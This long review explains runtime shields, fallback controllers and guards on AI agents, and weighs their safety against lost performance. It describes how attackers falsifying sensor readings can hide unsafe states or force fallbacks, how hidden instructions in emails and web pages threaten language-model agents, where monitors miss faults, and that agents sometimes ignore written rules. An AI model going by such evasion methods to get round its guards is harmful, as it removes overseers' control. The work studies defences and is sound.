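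In an ordinary run of about 20 m, the rover reached its goal without a safety stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the fallback triggered a safety stop within one 100-millisecond scan, though the rover still needed time to brake. A person has to confirm the stop before the network can drive again, so even a correct intervention can delay the task until the operator responds. In another run, a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still reached the goal without stopping, but the fallback slowed it several times, especially in the bends. Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs and don't report takeover rates, so the tests show that the protection works on a real robot but not how often it would interrupt regular use.

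## What happens when the model or the sensors are wrong?

The safety proof for a shield or fallback applies only when the machine moves as the model predicts and the decision module has the machine's correct state. If a model or sensor error makes the danger look smaller than it is, the fallback takes over too late. Engineers can widen the safety margin to cover the error, but then the fallback also takes over when there is no danger.

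### The rover with an uncertain position

At top speed, the fallback on Phan and colleagues' rover has to take over before the clearance drops below 0.41 m, and it returns control at 0.81 m. Suppose the rover calculates its clearance from a map and a position estimate that can be wrong by up to e.

If engineers ignore the error, the fallback may start with a true clearance of only 0.41 − e. Braking takes 0.2 m, so even a small error can bring the rover closer to an obstacle than the required 0.2 m, and an error of more than about 20 cm can cause a collision. To prevent both, engineers have to raise both thresholds by e. The last column of the table shows the width of the strip in which the rover's centre can travel at top speed along a corridor 2 m wide.

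| Position error e | Fallback must act before clearance drops below | Control returns at | Narrowest gap at top speed | Usable strip in a 2 m corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 m | 0.81 m | 1.02 m | 0.98 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.46 m | 0.86 m | 1.12 m | 0.88 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.51 m | 0.91 m | 1.22 m | 0.78 m |
| 0.20 m | 0.61 m | 1.01 m | 1.42 m | 0.58 m |

An error of 20 cm removes 41% of the strip, as much as halving the braking strength would. The higher return threshold can have an even larger effect. The rover needs a corridor at least 1.82 + 2e metres wide to get far enough from both walls for the learned controller to regain control. With an error of more than 9 cm, a 2 m corridor is too narrow, so after a single takeover the fallback stays in control until the rover reaches a wider place.

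Driving more slowly reduces the clearance the rover needs. At half speed, it needs only 0.26 m plus the error e, so with an error of 0.15 m it can get as close to obstacles as an accurate rover at full speed.

### When the machine changes

A shield can also become wrong after years of correct operation, because brakes wear out and loads change. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. For each obstacle, the shield keeps

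distance − mv²/(2F) ≥ 0

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The second term is the braking distance. Mass and braking force therefore determine which states are safe. Together with the maximum accelerating force, they also determine which commands are possible and where each one leads.

Stolz and colleagues trained five controllers with a mass of 1 and both forces at 2, then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and each force from 0.5 to 3.5. The vehicle needs four times its original braking distance at the weakest brake setting and 1.6 times at the highest mass. For every setting, they ran each controller 100 times under four conditions: the old shield, an updated shield, an updated shield and some further training, and an updated shield and a controller retrained from scratch.

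With the old shield, the vehicle collided with obstacles mainly when the brake was weak or the mass was high, because the shield still used the shorter braking distance. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions at every setting. With a weak brake, the updated shield intervened more often because it had to start braking earlier. With a strong brake, it gave the controller more freedom, and the vehicle reached its goal more often.

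Safety therefore didn't require retraining, and at most settings further training made little difference to performance. It helped mainly when the vehicle could accelerate harder than before. In that case, performance was slightly worse with the updated shield alone, and both a short period of training (200,000 steps) and full retraining (2 million steps) improved the reward and the share of runs that reached the goal.

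The intervention rate was a poor signal of when to retrain. It rose when the vehicle became lighter or could accelerate harder, but reward and goal-reaching often stayed the same or improved. Stolz and colleagues found the median reward more informative, but recommend combining it with measures such as goal-reaching because a controller can earn reward in unintended ways.

These results probably understate the performance loss from a change in practice. The simulation had no noise, and the updated shield received the exact new mass and forces. On a real machine, someone has to notice that the brake has weakened and measure by how much. Stolz and colleagues also expect larger performance losses in more complex systems and in controllers that work closer to their limits.

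### What a margin costs

Engineers who don't know the exact values can build the shield for the worst case. The clearest measurement of the resulting performance loss comes from Feng and colleagues' train simulations. On varying tracks, using measurements to narrow the uncertainty recovered most of the return that the worst-case shield had lost.

The performance loss also depends on how the safety filter uses the margin. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most error-tolerant safety filters still assume the true state is available, and that less work covers machines that have to estimate it. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) divides the filters that handle estimated states into two groups.

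Some filters check the command at the estimated state and add a safety term. They tend to permit collisions as the estimation error grows. Others accept a command only if it is safe in every state the machine could be in, which is safer but can rule out almost every command. If an obstacle lies straight ahead and the robot may be slightly to the left or right of its estimated position, steering left is safe in one case and unsafe in the other, and the same is true of steering right. The filter then rejects both directions, although either might have worked.

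Rober and colleagues combine the two methods. Their filter uses the worst possible state to calculate how the danger develops by itself, and the estimated state to decide which way to steer. A command could still be unsafe because its effect in the true state may differ from its effect in the estimated one. The system can calculate a limit on this difference after choosing a command, and if the safety margin exceeds the limit, the command is certainly safe.

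A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network trained to reduce the margin wherever simulated runs show it is larger than needed. It is less cautious and needs less computing, but has no formal guarantee. In simulations of a simple vehicle and a quadrotor, both versions prevented collisions, while the earlier methods either allowed collisions or were too cautious. The learned version also guided a four-legged robot through a field of obstacles despite position errors that made the robot collide when it used a standard filter.

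A wider margin can sometimes make a machine run more smoothly. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that uses a continually corrected state estimate. The corrections can push the estimate back and forth across the safety boundary, which makes the command change rapidly. Allowing for larger corrections than actually occurred reduced this chattering. But a safety margin doesn't necessarily keep the motion stable. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) points out that once a filter starts to intervene, delays and inaccurate commands can affect stability even if the filter still keeps the machine within its limits.

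### False measurements

A margin works only if the error has a known limit, but an attacker who controls a sensor can report any value. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks when a decision module can still apply its switching rule in that case.

Suppose a machine becomes unsafe when its load exceeds 0.8, and an attacker may control one of the two sensors that measure the load. If one sensor reads 0.2 and the other reads 0.9, either reading could be false, and no algorithm can tell which from the readings alone. Switching to the fallback may be unnecessary, but not switching may leave the machine running at an unsafe load. A third sensor solves the problem because at least two of the three readings will be correct and will agree.

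Al-Eryani proves a general version of this rule. Suppose the attacker controls up to q measurement channels and can influence the learned controller, and the measurements contain no noise. A decision module that leaves the learned controller in charge until the state crosses the switching threshold can guarantee safety if and only if the remaining channels still determine the state after any 2q channels are removed. The number is 2q because, if two states differ on only 2q channels, the attacker can falsify q of them and make the other q look like the falsified ones. Otherwise, the module can't provide both safety and uninterrupted operation. The proof also requires that the learned controller can steer the system into the state the attacker is hiding, which wasn't possible in a test with only one or two actuators.

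The test system is a simulated mobile network with six radio cells arranged in a ring. A learned controller moves traffic between cells, and a cell counts as overloaded when its load deviates from the target by 1 or more. The decision module receives six measurements based on reports from phones, which an attacker could falsify, and two from trusted counters inside the base stations. This network can tolerate one false channel. Al-Eryani attacked it through two channels and compared several decision modules over 30 steps.

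| Rule for handing over to the fallback | Largest load deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| One possible state, selected by the attacker, is over the threshold | 52.9 | Never |
| An ordinary average-based estimate (least squares) is over the threshold | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| The possible states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Any possible state is over the threshold | 0.580 | Step 13 |

The last rule is the best in theory. Without noise, it never misses a dangerous state, because the true state is always among the possible ones, and it keeps the learned controller running eight steps longer than the rule that reacts to any disagreement. But its measurements cover several past steps, so it has to project the possible states forward to the present. Without this projection, the load deviation reached 18.5. The ordinary estimate also kept the network safe in this attack, but it isn't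 guaranteed to do so in others.

Even under the best rule, an attacker can trigger the fallback at will by pushing the load up to the threshold. The protection replaces a possible safety failure with lost operating time, and the attacker controls how much time is lost.

Adding trusted measurements helped far more than improving the calculations. With a third trusted counter, the network could tolerate false data on all six phone-based channels, because the three counters determined the state on their own. Narrowing the safety rule also helped. With two counters, the network tolerated two false channels when the rule covered only one cell, and three when it covered only the total load. In 32 other simulated networks, limiting the rule to the total load raised the number of false channels tolerated in 78% of cases, but never in networks arranged as a one-way chain.

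Al-Eryani also tested a decision module that reads only messages between software agents and computes trust scores from how well they agree. The load left the safe range at step 16, while the lowest trust score was still 0.48. The module lowered an agent's score from 1.00 to 0.02 when only that agent was wrong. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety if all the agents rely on the same false data.

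Ordinary noise makes the set of possible states larger. If the total noise over the measurement period is at most v, the possible states can differ by up to 2v/γ, where γ measures how clearly the channels show a change in the load. For the six-cell network, γ is 0.913 and the fallback takes over at a deviation of 0.30. With v = 0.03, the possible states differ by up to 0.066, so the learned controller is certain to stay in charge only up to a deviation of 0.234. The last rule in the table remains safe with noise, but with v = 0.1 this limit falls to 0.081, and the learned controller loses most of the range in which it is certain to stay in charge.

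Small model errors can make a network seem more tolerant of false channels than it is. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's model from 400 samples, the result differed from the true model by only 0.14%, but a standard test then showed that the network could tolerate three false channels instead of the correct number, one. Requiring a minimum value for γ, so that differences too faint to measure don't count, gave the correct answer.

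The results come from a simplified linear model, and Al-Eryani claims only that the mechanisms are valid, not the exact numbers. The attack also requires good knowledge of the network. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the false data left detectable traces in 92% of 400 trials.

### Errors with a known rate

Random errors are easier to handle because engineers can measure how often they occur. Al-Eryani contrasts the attack with a model by Sylvester Kaczmarek, which treats the monitor as a sensor whose miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays have been measured. Kaczmarek uses these measurements to derive a limit on the risk of failure over a given period. They can't give such a limit for an attacker, who can cause a miss whenever it does the most harm.

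If a dangerous situation arises once an hour and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss in 100 hours is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

False alarms reduce the time a learned controller can operate. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* describes a robot controller that makes a decision every 2 milliseconds. After an intervention, its supervisor keeps the robot in a safe state for at least 2 seconds or until it is stable. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm and each one interrupts the learned controller for 2 seconds, then at 500 checks per second the controller runs for an average of 20 seconds between false alarms and loses about 9% of its operating time. At ten checks per second, it would lose only 0.2%.

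Kaczmarek assumes that an attacker has full access to the robot's perception system but none to the supervisor. In Al-Eryani's attack, the supervisor can fail even if its software is intact, because the attacker only needs to falsify its measurements.

Multiplying the controller's error rate by the monitor's can also underestimate how often errors go undetected. *Reasoning about the Reliability* explains that when one of two safety channels fails, the situation is more likely to be a difficult one, so the other is more likely to fail too. Suppose a camera-based controller and its monitor make mistakes only in fog, which occurs 2% of the time. In fog, the controller proposes a dangerous action in 5% of decisions, and the monitor misses half of these actions. Overall, the controller errs once in 1,000 decisions and the monitor would fail in 1% of situations. Multiplying these rates gives one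 undetected error in 100,000 decisions, but the true figure is one in 2,000.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds whatever the learned controller does, but only within the limits assumed in the proof and only if the fallback is strong enough for the situation. In another of Al-Eryani's simulations, an attacker generated traffic with real phones, so all measurements were accurate. The network stayed safe with 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5, because the fallback couldn't move the traffic away fast enough.

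Checking the assumptions during operation also reduces performance. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a system that starts with a wide margin already known to be safe, and reduces it only after collecting enough evidence that a narrower one would do. At each step, the system compares the predicted safety with the observed result. In the paper's example, the evidence score starts at 1, grows by 5% whenever the error stays within the narrower margin, and falls by 45% whenever it doesn't. Once the score reaches 20, the system can conclude that the chance of exceeding the narrower margin was below 10% per step at some point during the test. If that margin is too narrow throughout, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the system checks.

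This takes at least 62 steps without an error, or about 6 seconds for the rover, and each error sets the test back by about 12 steps. Exceeding the margin doesn't always cause a crash, but a 10% risk per step is still very high for a machine that makes ten decisions a second. Showing a risk below 0.1% with the same method would take almost 6,000 steps without an error, or 10 minutes, and each error would set the test back by about 1,400 steps. Until then, the learned controller has to work with the wide margin. The result also describes past conditions, so Trakas and colleagues add a buffer in case the risk increases later.

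A monitor that detects faulty perception needs examples of faults. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) limits the probability that such a monitor misses a fault to

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where δ is the miss rate the designer accepts, n is the number of examples used to set the alarm threshold, and TV measures how much the faults in operation differ from those examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ = 5%, 99 examples and no difference, the limit is 6%. If TV is 0.1, it rises to 16%, and more examples of the old faults can lower it by at most one percentage point. Engineers would have to collect new examples under the new conditions, or accept a lower δ and the additional false alarms that usually come with it.

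## What do runtime guards on language-model agents cost?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions such as sending an email, running code or transferring money. It acts through tool calls, structured requests that other software carries out. A runtime guard checks each call before it runs, much as a shield checks a robot's command. The check often takes only milliseconds, while the model takes seconds to choose an action. Guards hurt performance more when they stop harmless tasks, restrict how the agent can plan, call another language model or make the agent wait for a person.

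Some guards enforce hand-written code. Others enforce code written by a language model, or use a learned classifier to estimate whether a request is dangerous. Hand-written code is the closest of the three to a verified shield. Engineers can also inspect code written by a language model, but they have to check that it matches the original rule. They can't do the same with a classifier, because it has no explicit rule to inspect.

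### From a written rule to an enforced action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Suppose a user wants to approve any transfer to someone outside the family:

1. A person writes the rule in three parts: a trigger (the agent is about to transfer money), a check (the recipient is not a family member) and an enforcement (ask the user).
2. When the agent proposes a transfer, AgentSpec intercepts the call before it runs and finds the rules with this trigger.
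3. A short program evaluates the check, using the proposed call and the agent's steps so far.
4. If the recipient is a family member, the transfer goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, AgentSpec asks the user.

Other rules can stop the task, substitute an action chosen in advance, or prompt the language model to reconsider. A substitute action serves as a fallback controller, while stopping the task is like a fallback that only halts the machine.

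If the trigger catches every transfer and the check is correct, no money goes to a stranger without the user's approval. But the agent could still pay a family member twice or send the wrong amount, because the guard guarantees only that the rule is followed. Unlike Alshiekh and colleagues' shield for the water tank, the guard has no model of what will happen after the action.

Loading a rule takes 1.42 ms on average. Each check takes 2.83 ms for an agent that writes and runs code, and 1.11 ms for one that directs a household robot. These agents take 25.4 and 9.82 seconds per run, so even ten checks would add only about 0.1% to either run. The checks take about as long as those of Black-Box Simplex for seven robots, but they matter less because the agents are so slow. Waiting for a person's approval adds much more delay. If a user takes 10 seconds to approve an action, the coding agent's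 run takes about 40% longer.

### Tasks that the rules stop

AgentSpec lowered the household robot's completion rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have finished. It also stopped the robot from completing any hazardous tasks. Without the guard, the robot had completed up to 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard.

Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous tasks, and one rule about pouring covered 96 of them. That rule permits pouring only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so it would also stop a harmless pour onto an unlisted object. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the types of hazard in the test. The result is good evidence that code can enforce a known rule, but little evidence about hazards they didn't foresee.

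Wang and colleagues tested the coding agent on 750 dangerous requests. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs, found 58 harmless and let them run, so 17% of the interventions were unnecessary.

That share would probably be higher in ordinary work, where dangerous code is rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous, and a guard flags every dangerous call and 1% of the harmless ones. About 10 of every 11 interventions would then be unnecessary.

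A rule can also help the agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests small Python checks that take a tool call and the current database state as input. Some of the calls they block would have changed the database in ways that made the task impossible to complete. The protected agent can therefore score higher than the unprotected one, as with robots that crash without a shield.

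*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a guard that enforces coded business rules on 164 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, with four trials per task. The agents had the same rules in writing but didn't always follow them. In the runs where the guard rejected at least one call, enforcement improved compliance without lowering task success. Average run time changed by less than 7% and the cost of using the models by less than 4%.

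### Plans made before the data arrive

A guard can reduce performance even if it never blocks a call. CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) protects agents from instructions hidden in outside material such as emails and web pages. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a program containing all the tool calls the task might need. A second model reads the outside material but cannot call tools. The system runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can apply further rules to each call. An email can influence which planned steps the program takes, but it cannot add new ones.

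Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested this design with five language models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, an industrial-maintenance benchmark in which a lead agent delegates work to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

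Peters-Gill and colleagues configured none of CaMeL's optional rules, so the loss came entirely from separating the plan from the data. Most failures occurred because the agent could not change its plan. Sometimes it became clear that another step was needed only after a tool had returned its result. An ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps in its program. In other runs, a specialised agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, which the program then used as if it were the data requested.

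Like the flight limits of the Boeing 777, this cost doesn't show up in an intervention rate.

With 112 tasks, the result for a single model has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so the average loss is more reliable than any one model's. A stricter version, which also protects the messages between agents, lost another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest models. For both versions, Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to describe the output format of every tool, because the planning model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any. Without these descriptions, neither version reached a reasonable success rate.

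Other tests of CaMeL found a much lower success rate. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a competing guard, reports that with no attack, CaMeL completed only 29.97% of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks. CaMeL reduces the success rate of stronger models less, so this figure may soon be out of date.

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the agent doesn't know what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to this case by adding steps that observe the screen and verify its contents. The average plan grew from 19.8 to 41.1 tool calls, and from 72 to 213 lines of code.

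### Extra time and tokens

Guards that make extra LLM calls take longer and process more tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers usually charge. The table compares each guarded agent with the same agent unguarded. The token figures for AgentSys, Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL come from *AgentSys*. The run times for Progent, DRIFT and Tool-Guard come from *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which introduces Tool-Guard. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a guard that sets up a contract for each task and checks the agent's actions against it.

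| Guard | Benchmark | Run time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGrant | AgentDojo | 1.32 times | 1.37 times |
| TraceGrant | ASB, with shorter tasks | 1.41 times | 1.25 times |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Tool-Guard | AgentDojo | 3.7 times | – |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo | 7.3 times | 2.9 times |
| AgentSys | AgentDojo | – | 4.0 times |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | – | 7.4 times |

Token use is a poor guide to delay. Progent and DRIFT used similar numbers of tokens, but DRIFT took about six times as long. The two measurements come from different experiments, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

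The measured overhead also depends on how token use is averaged. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. The table's figure of 7.4 times is much higher, but it compares totals for the benchmark, which a few very long tasks can raise without affecting the median. The lower figures also exclude the tokens for tool descriptions.

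Guards on language-model agents can have smaller slowdown ratios than shields on robots but add much longer delays. Corsi and colleagues' shield has a slowdown factor of 40, which could mean only a few milliseconds. TraceGrant's factor on AgentDojo is 1.32, but that adds 7.3 seconds per task, mostly because it makes one more LLM call on average.

Guards that make no extra LLM calls add very little time. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules inside the operating system. With 32 rules, it added 1.9% to the run time of a recorded series of 68 agent actions. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%, even for software that constantly accesses files and starts programs. None of the actions broke a rule, so these figures don't include the time needed to intervene.

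*AgentWall* (2026) reports that its guard took an average of 0.198 ms to allow a call, reject it or refer it to the user, in a test of only a handful of calls. In one case, the guard rejected a command to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user. The mistake hardly affected the measured delay, but in practice it could have stopped the task.

*SARC* (2026) advises against asking another language model whether an action is acceptable, because the second model doubles the delay per step and is as unpredictable as the agent. As a compromise, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a second model only in doubtful cases. It first checks the record of what the agent has done, which takes less than 10 ms per run, and passes only 3.1% of decisions to the model. The average delay is 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds if the model checks every action. An action that needs the model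 still waits about 1.2 seconds.

### Rules that a language model writes

A language model can save engineers the work of turning written rules into code. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model three example rules and a tenth of the dangerous cases for each of the two agents. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. For the household robot, they report a precision of 95.56% (the share of interventions that were justified) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of unsafe cases caught). Elsewhere, they give 95.56% as the share of unsafe cases caught, so the true detection rate is unclear.

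Some of the generated rules were stricter than necessary. One banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Another made an autonomous car brake suddenly for any obstacle within 5 metres, while the hand-written rule adjusted the distances at which the car follows, yields and overtakes. The generated rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios, and the hand-written ones in all eight.

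Translating instructions into formal rules can also take longer than enforcing them. In *VIGIL* (2026), a language model translates an agent's written instructions into formal rules, and a logic program checks the agent's actions against them. The process takes 4.38 seconds per run. The language model accounts for 92.5% of that time, while the check takes 0.27 seconds. If the instructions stay the same, the system can store the translation and reuse it.

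*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated laboratory robot, which allows a closer comparison with the robots in earlier sections. For example, a safety manual might forbid mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite. A language model turns this rule into a form that lists the substances, the actions concerned (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check and the response. Ordinary software then compiles the form into a monitor, and no language model runs while the robot is moving. Before each movement, the monitor checks what the containers hold and can allow, change or block the command.

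The robot's controller had learned from demonstrations. The guard, which also limits the robot's speed and joint positions, changed or blocked between 0.07% and 0.42% of commands, depending on the task. The table shows five of the 14 tasks.

| Task | Commands changed or blocked | Success without guard | Success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 0.07% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Picking up an object | 0.12% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
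| Heating a liquid | 0.29% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Pouring | 0.31% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Cleaning a beaker | 0.42% | 8.3% | 15.0% |

These rates are lower than for Maderbacher and colleagues' race car, but they still mean frequent interventions. In a separate pouring test, the robot received about 20 commands per second. At that speed, a 0.07% rate means one changed command every 71 seconds, and a 0.42% rate means one every 12 seconds. SOTER's drone had about one takeover per hour, although each lasted much longer than a single command.

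The guard didn't reduce the success rate in any of the 14 tasks, but the improvements are uncertain because most are smaller than the variation between repetitions. Yang and colleagues also give the number of runs per task as 30 in one place and 90 in another, and a reported success rate of 95.0% is impossible with either number.

The separate pouring test used a weak controller and conditions designed to cause accidents. The guard changed 3.2% of commands, about ten times the share in ordinary pouring. With the guard, the success rate rose from 10% to 40%, and the average run time rose from 24.1 to 27.4 seconds.

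In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios, which showed how much translation errors reduce protection. Monitors built from people's translations caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios and raised 4 false alarms, while monitors built from a specially trained language model's translations caught 41 and raised 7. The 16 unsafe scenarios missed with people's translations required types of monitor that the system didn't have, so even a perfect translation would have missed them.

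When Yang and colleagues replaced an untrained translator with their best one, unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% and task success rose from 69.7% to 81.2%. The guard was on in both cases, so these figures measure the effect of better translation, not of adding a guard. All the results come from simulation.

### Classifiers that switch to another model

Some public AI services use an arrangement that resembles Simplex. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Unlike in a Simplex system, both the decision module and the fallback are learned, and neither has a safety proof.

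Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests. It didn't say how many fallbacks were unnecessary. If a session contained 20 requests and each had the same independent chance of a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. This conversion is rough because flagged requests probably cluster in certain conversations.

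Fallback rates also vary widely between users. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might have used the fallback nearly all the time. Anthropic has since announced a substantial reduction in unnecessary fallbacks for biology. A blogger at rentierdigital reports that 69% of the work in an informal coding test went to the weaker model. This is weak evidence, but it suggests the rate for some tasks could be far above the average.

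The launch figure may be out of date. According to the software company Kilo, Fable 5 went offline three days after launch and returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that a later version passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, but gives no fallback rate. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives no rate for Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. The newsletter *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.

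On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so material the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. The user sees a notice when this happens. As in the original Simplex, the weaker model keeps control for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back can trigger another fallback if the flagged request is still in the conversation.

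If a session stays on the weaker model after a fallback, that model answers a larger share of requests. Suppose 5% of sessions fall back at a random point and never switch back. The weaker model then answers about 2.5% of all requests. If its answers are worth 80% as much as the stronger model's, the average loss is 0.5%, but the loss is 20% for a user whose requests all go to the weaker model.

The stronger model may still do well on tests where fallbacks are rare. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. In the first version, Fable and Mythos were the same model with different safeguards. If that is still true, the safeguards lowered the score on this benchmark by at most about 0.7 percentage points, and the difference could be due to chance.

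Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to another model. In programs that use Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 directly, a flagged request returns only a reason for stopping unless developers have set up switching. Anthropic bills the fallback's answer at the weaker model's price, and also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output.

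Users can judge how much a guard reduces performance only if they know when a fallback occurs. The programmer and blogger Willison notes that Anthropic at first didn't notify users when it limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that after researchers complained, the company announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Before that change, a user who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or a safeguard had intervened.

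## Does general AI meet the conditions that keep shields cheap?

Shields and fallbacks can work with little loss of performance on machines such as rovers and trains because these machines largely meet five conditions. General AI systems meet them only in part. A robot run by a general model meets most of them for its movements, and a software agent can meet them inside a closed workspace. Nobody knows how to meet most of them for an AI adviser that answers questions on any subject.

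The conditions are:

- The state is small, and the decision module can observe it. Phan and colleagues' rover needs little more than its speed and its distance from obstacles, so each check is simple.
- A model predicts how each action changes the state. A shield with a vague model has to block more actions.
- Engineers can write down the safety rule. For the rover, it is a minimum distance.
- The fallback can keep the machine safe from most states, which leaves the learned controller free to use them.
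- The fallback has time to act before harm occurs.

If a condition fails, engineers may still be able to build a guard, but it will block more harmless actions or guarantee less.

The table applies the conditions to three examples. A household robot carries out spoken requests, and a general model trained on images and text chooses its actions. A software agent converts a company's customer records to a new format. An adviser answers health questions, and any harm comes from what people do with the answers.

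| Condition | Household robot | Software agent | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, observable state | Holds for position and speed | Achievable in a closed workspace | Achievable only for narrow questions |
| Model of effects | Holds for movement | Achievable in a closed workspace | Unsolved |
| Written safety rule | Holds for collisions and speed | Achievable for permissions and spending | Achievable for items such as maximum doses, otherwise unsolved |
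| Safe fallback | Holds where stopping is safe | Achievable for changes the system can undo | Achievable for some questions, by referral to a person |
| Time to act | Usually holds | Usually holds before an action, often not after it | Achievable if a person checks each answer |

### Observing the state and predicting effects

A shield can keep the household robot's arm from hitting someone, because the robot can measure the arm's position and speed, and its next movement can be predicted well from physics. Stopping the robot from handing over the wrong medicine is harder, because the camera doesn't show who should take which tablets. Designers could narrow the task by giving the robot a list of prescriptions and letting it handle only labelled packets.

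*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make more of the state available to a checker. Foundation models, which are large models that developers can use for many tasks, would turn camera images into an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships, and the checker would apply its rules to that list. But if the model leaves a pedestrian off the list, the vehicle can hit the pedestrian even when the check is logically correct. The paper therefore proposes that each component report its uncertainty, so that the system can tighten its limits or hand over to the fallback. As with the rover's position error, this uncertainty makes the protection more cautious.

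A software agent's state can be large, but software can record it exactly. If the agent works on an isolated copy of the customer records, the guard can run each change there and inspect the result before anything reaches the real database. This is often better than checking a robot's action against a model, because the guard tests the action itself. The method doesn't work for an email, because its effect depends on the recipient.

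The adviser's effects always depend on what people do with its advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. It suggests describing a set of possible behaviours instead and proving safety for all of them. Suppose someone asks the adviser for the maximum dose of a painkiller. If the set includes people who would deliberately exceed the dose, the guard may have to block the answer. If it includes only careful readers, the guard allows the answer, but the guarantee doesn't cover anyone else. With a set broad enough to cover everyone, the guard could block most useful advice.

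People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them. A safety record from before that change would no longer predict the accident rate.

Small modelling errors add up over a long task. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

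(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. With ε = 0.1%, this lower limit is 90% after 100 actions and 37% after 1,000. The true probability of staying safe may be higher, since many errors do no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but the total risk falls only if the new check uses better information or the system stops when it fails.

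### Writing the rule

A rule for the household robot's movements can be exact even if nobody has a formal definition of correct object recognition. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car without one. The rule could limit the robot's speed near people, but "do no harm" would also cover spoiled food and wrong medicines.

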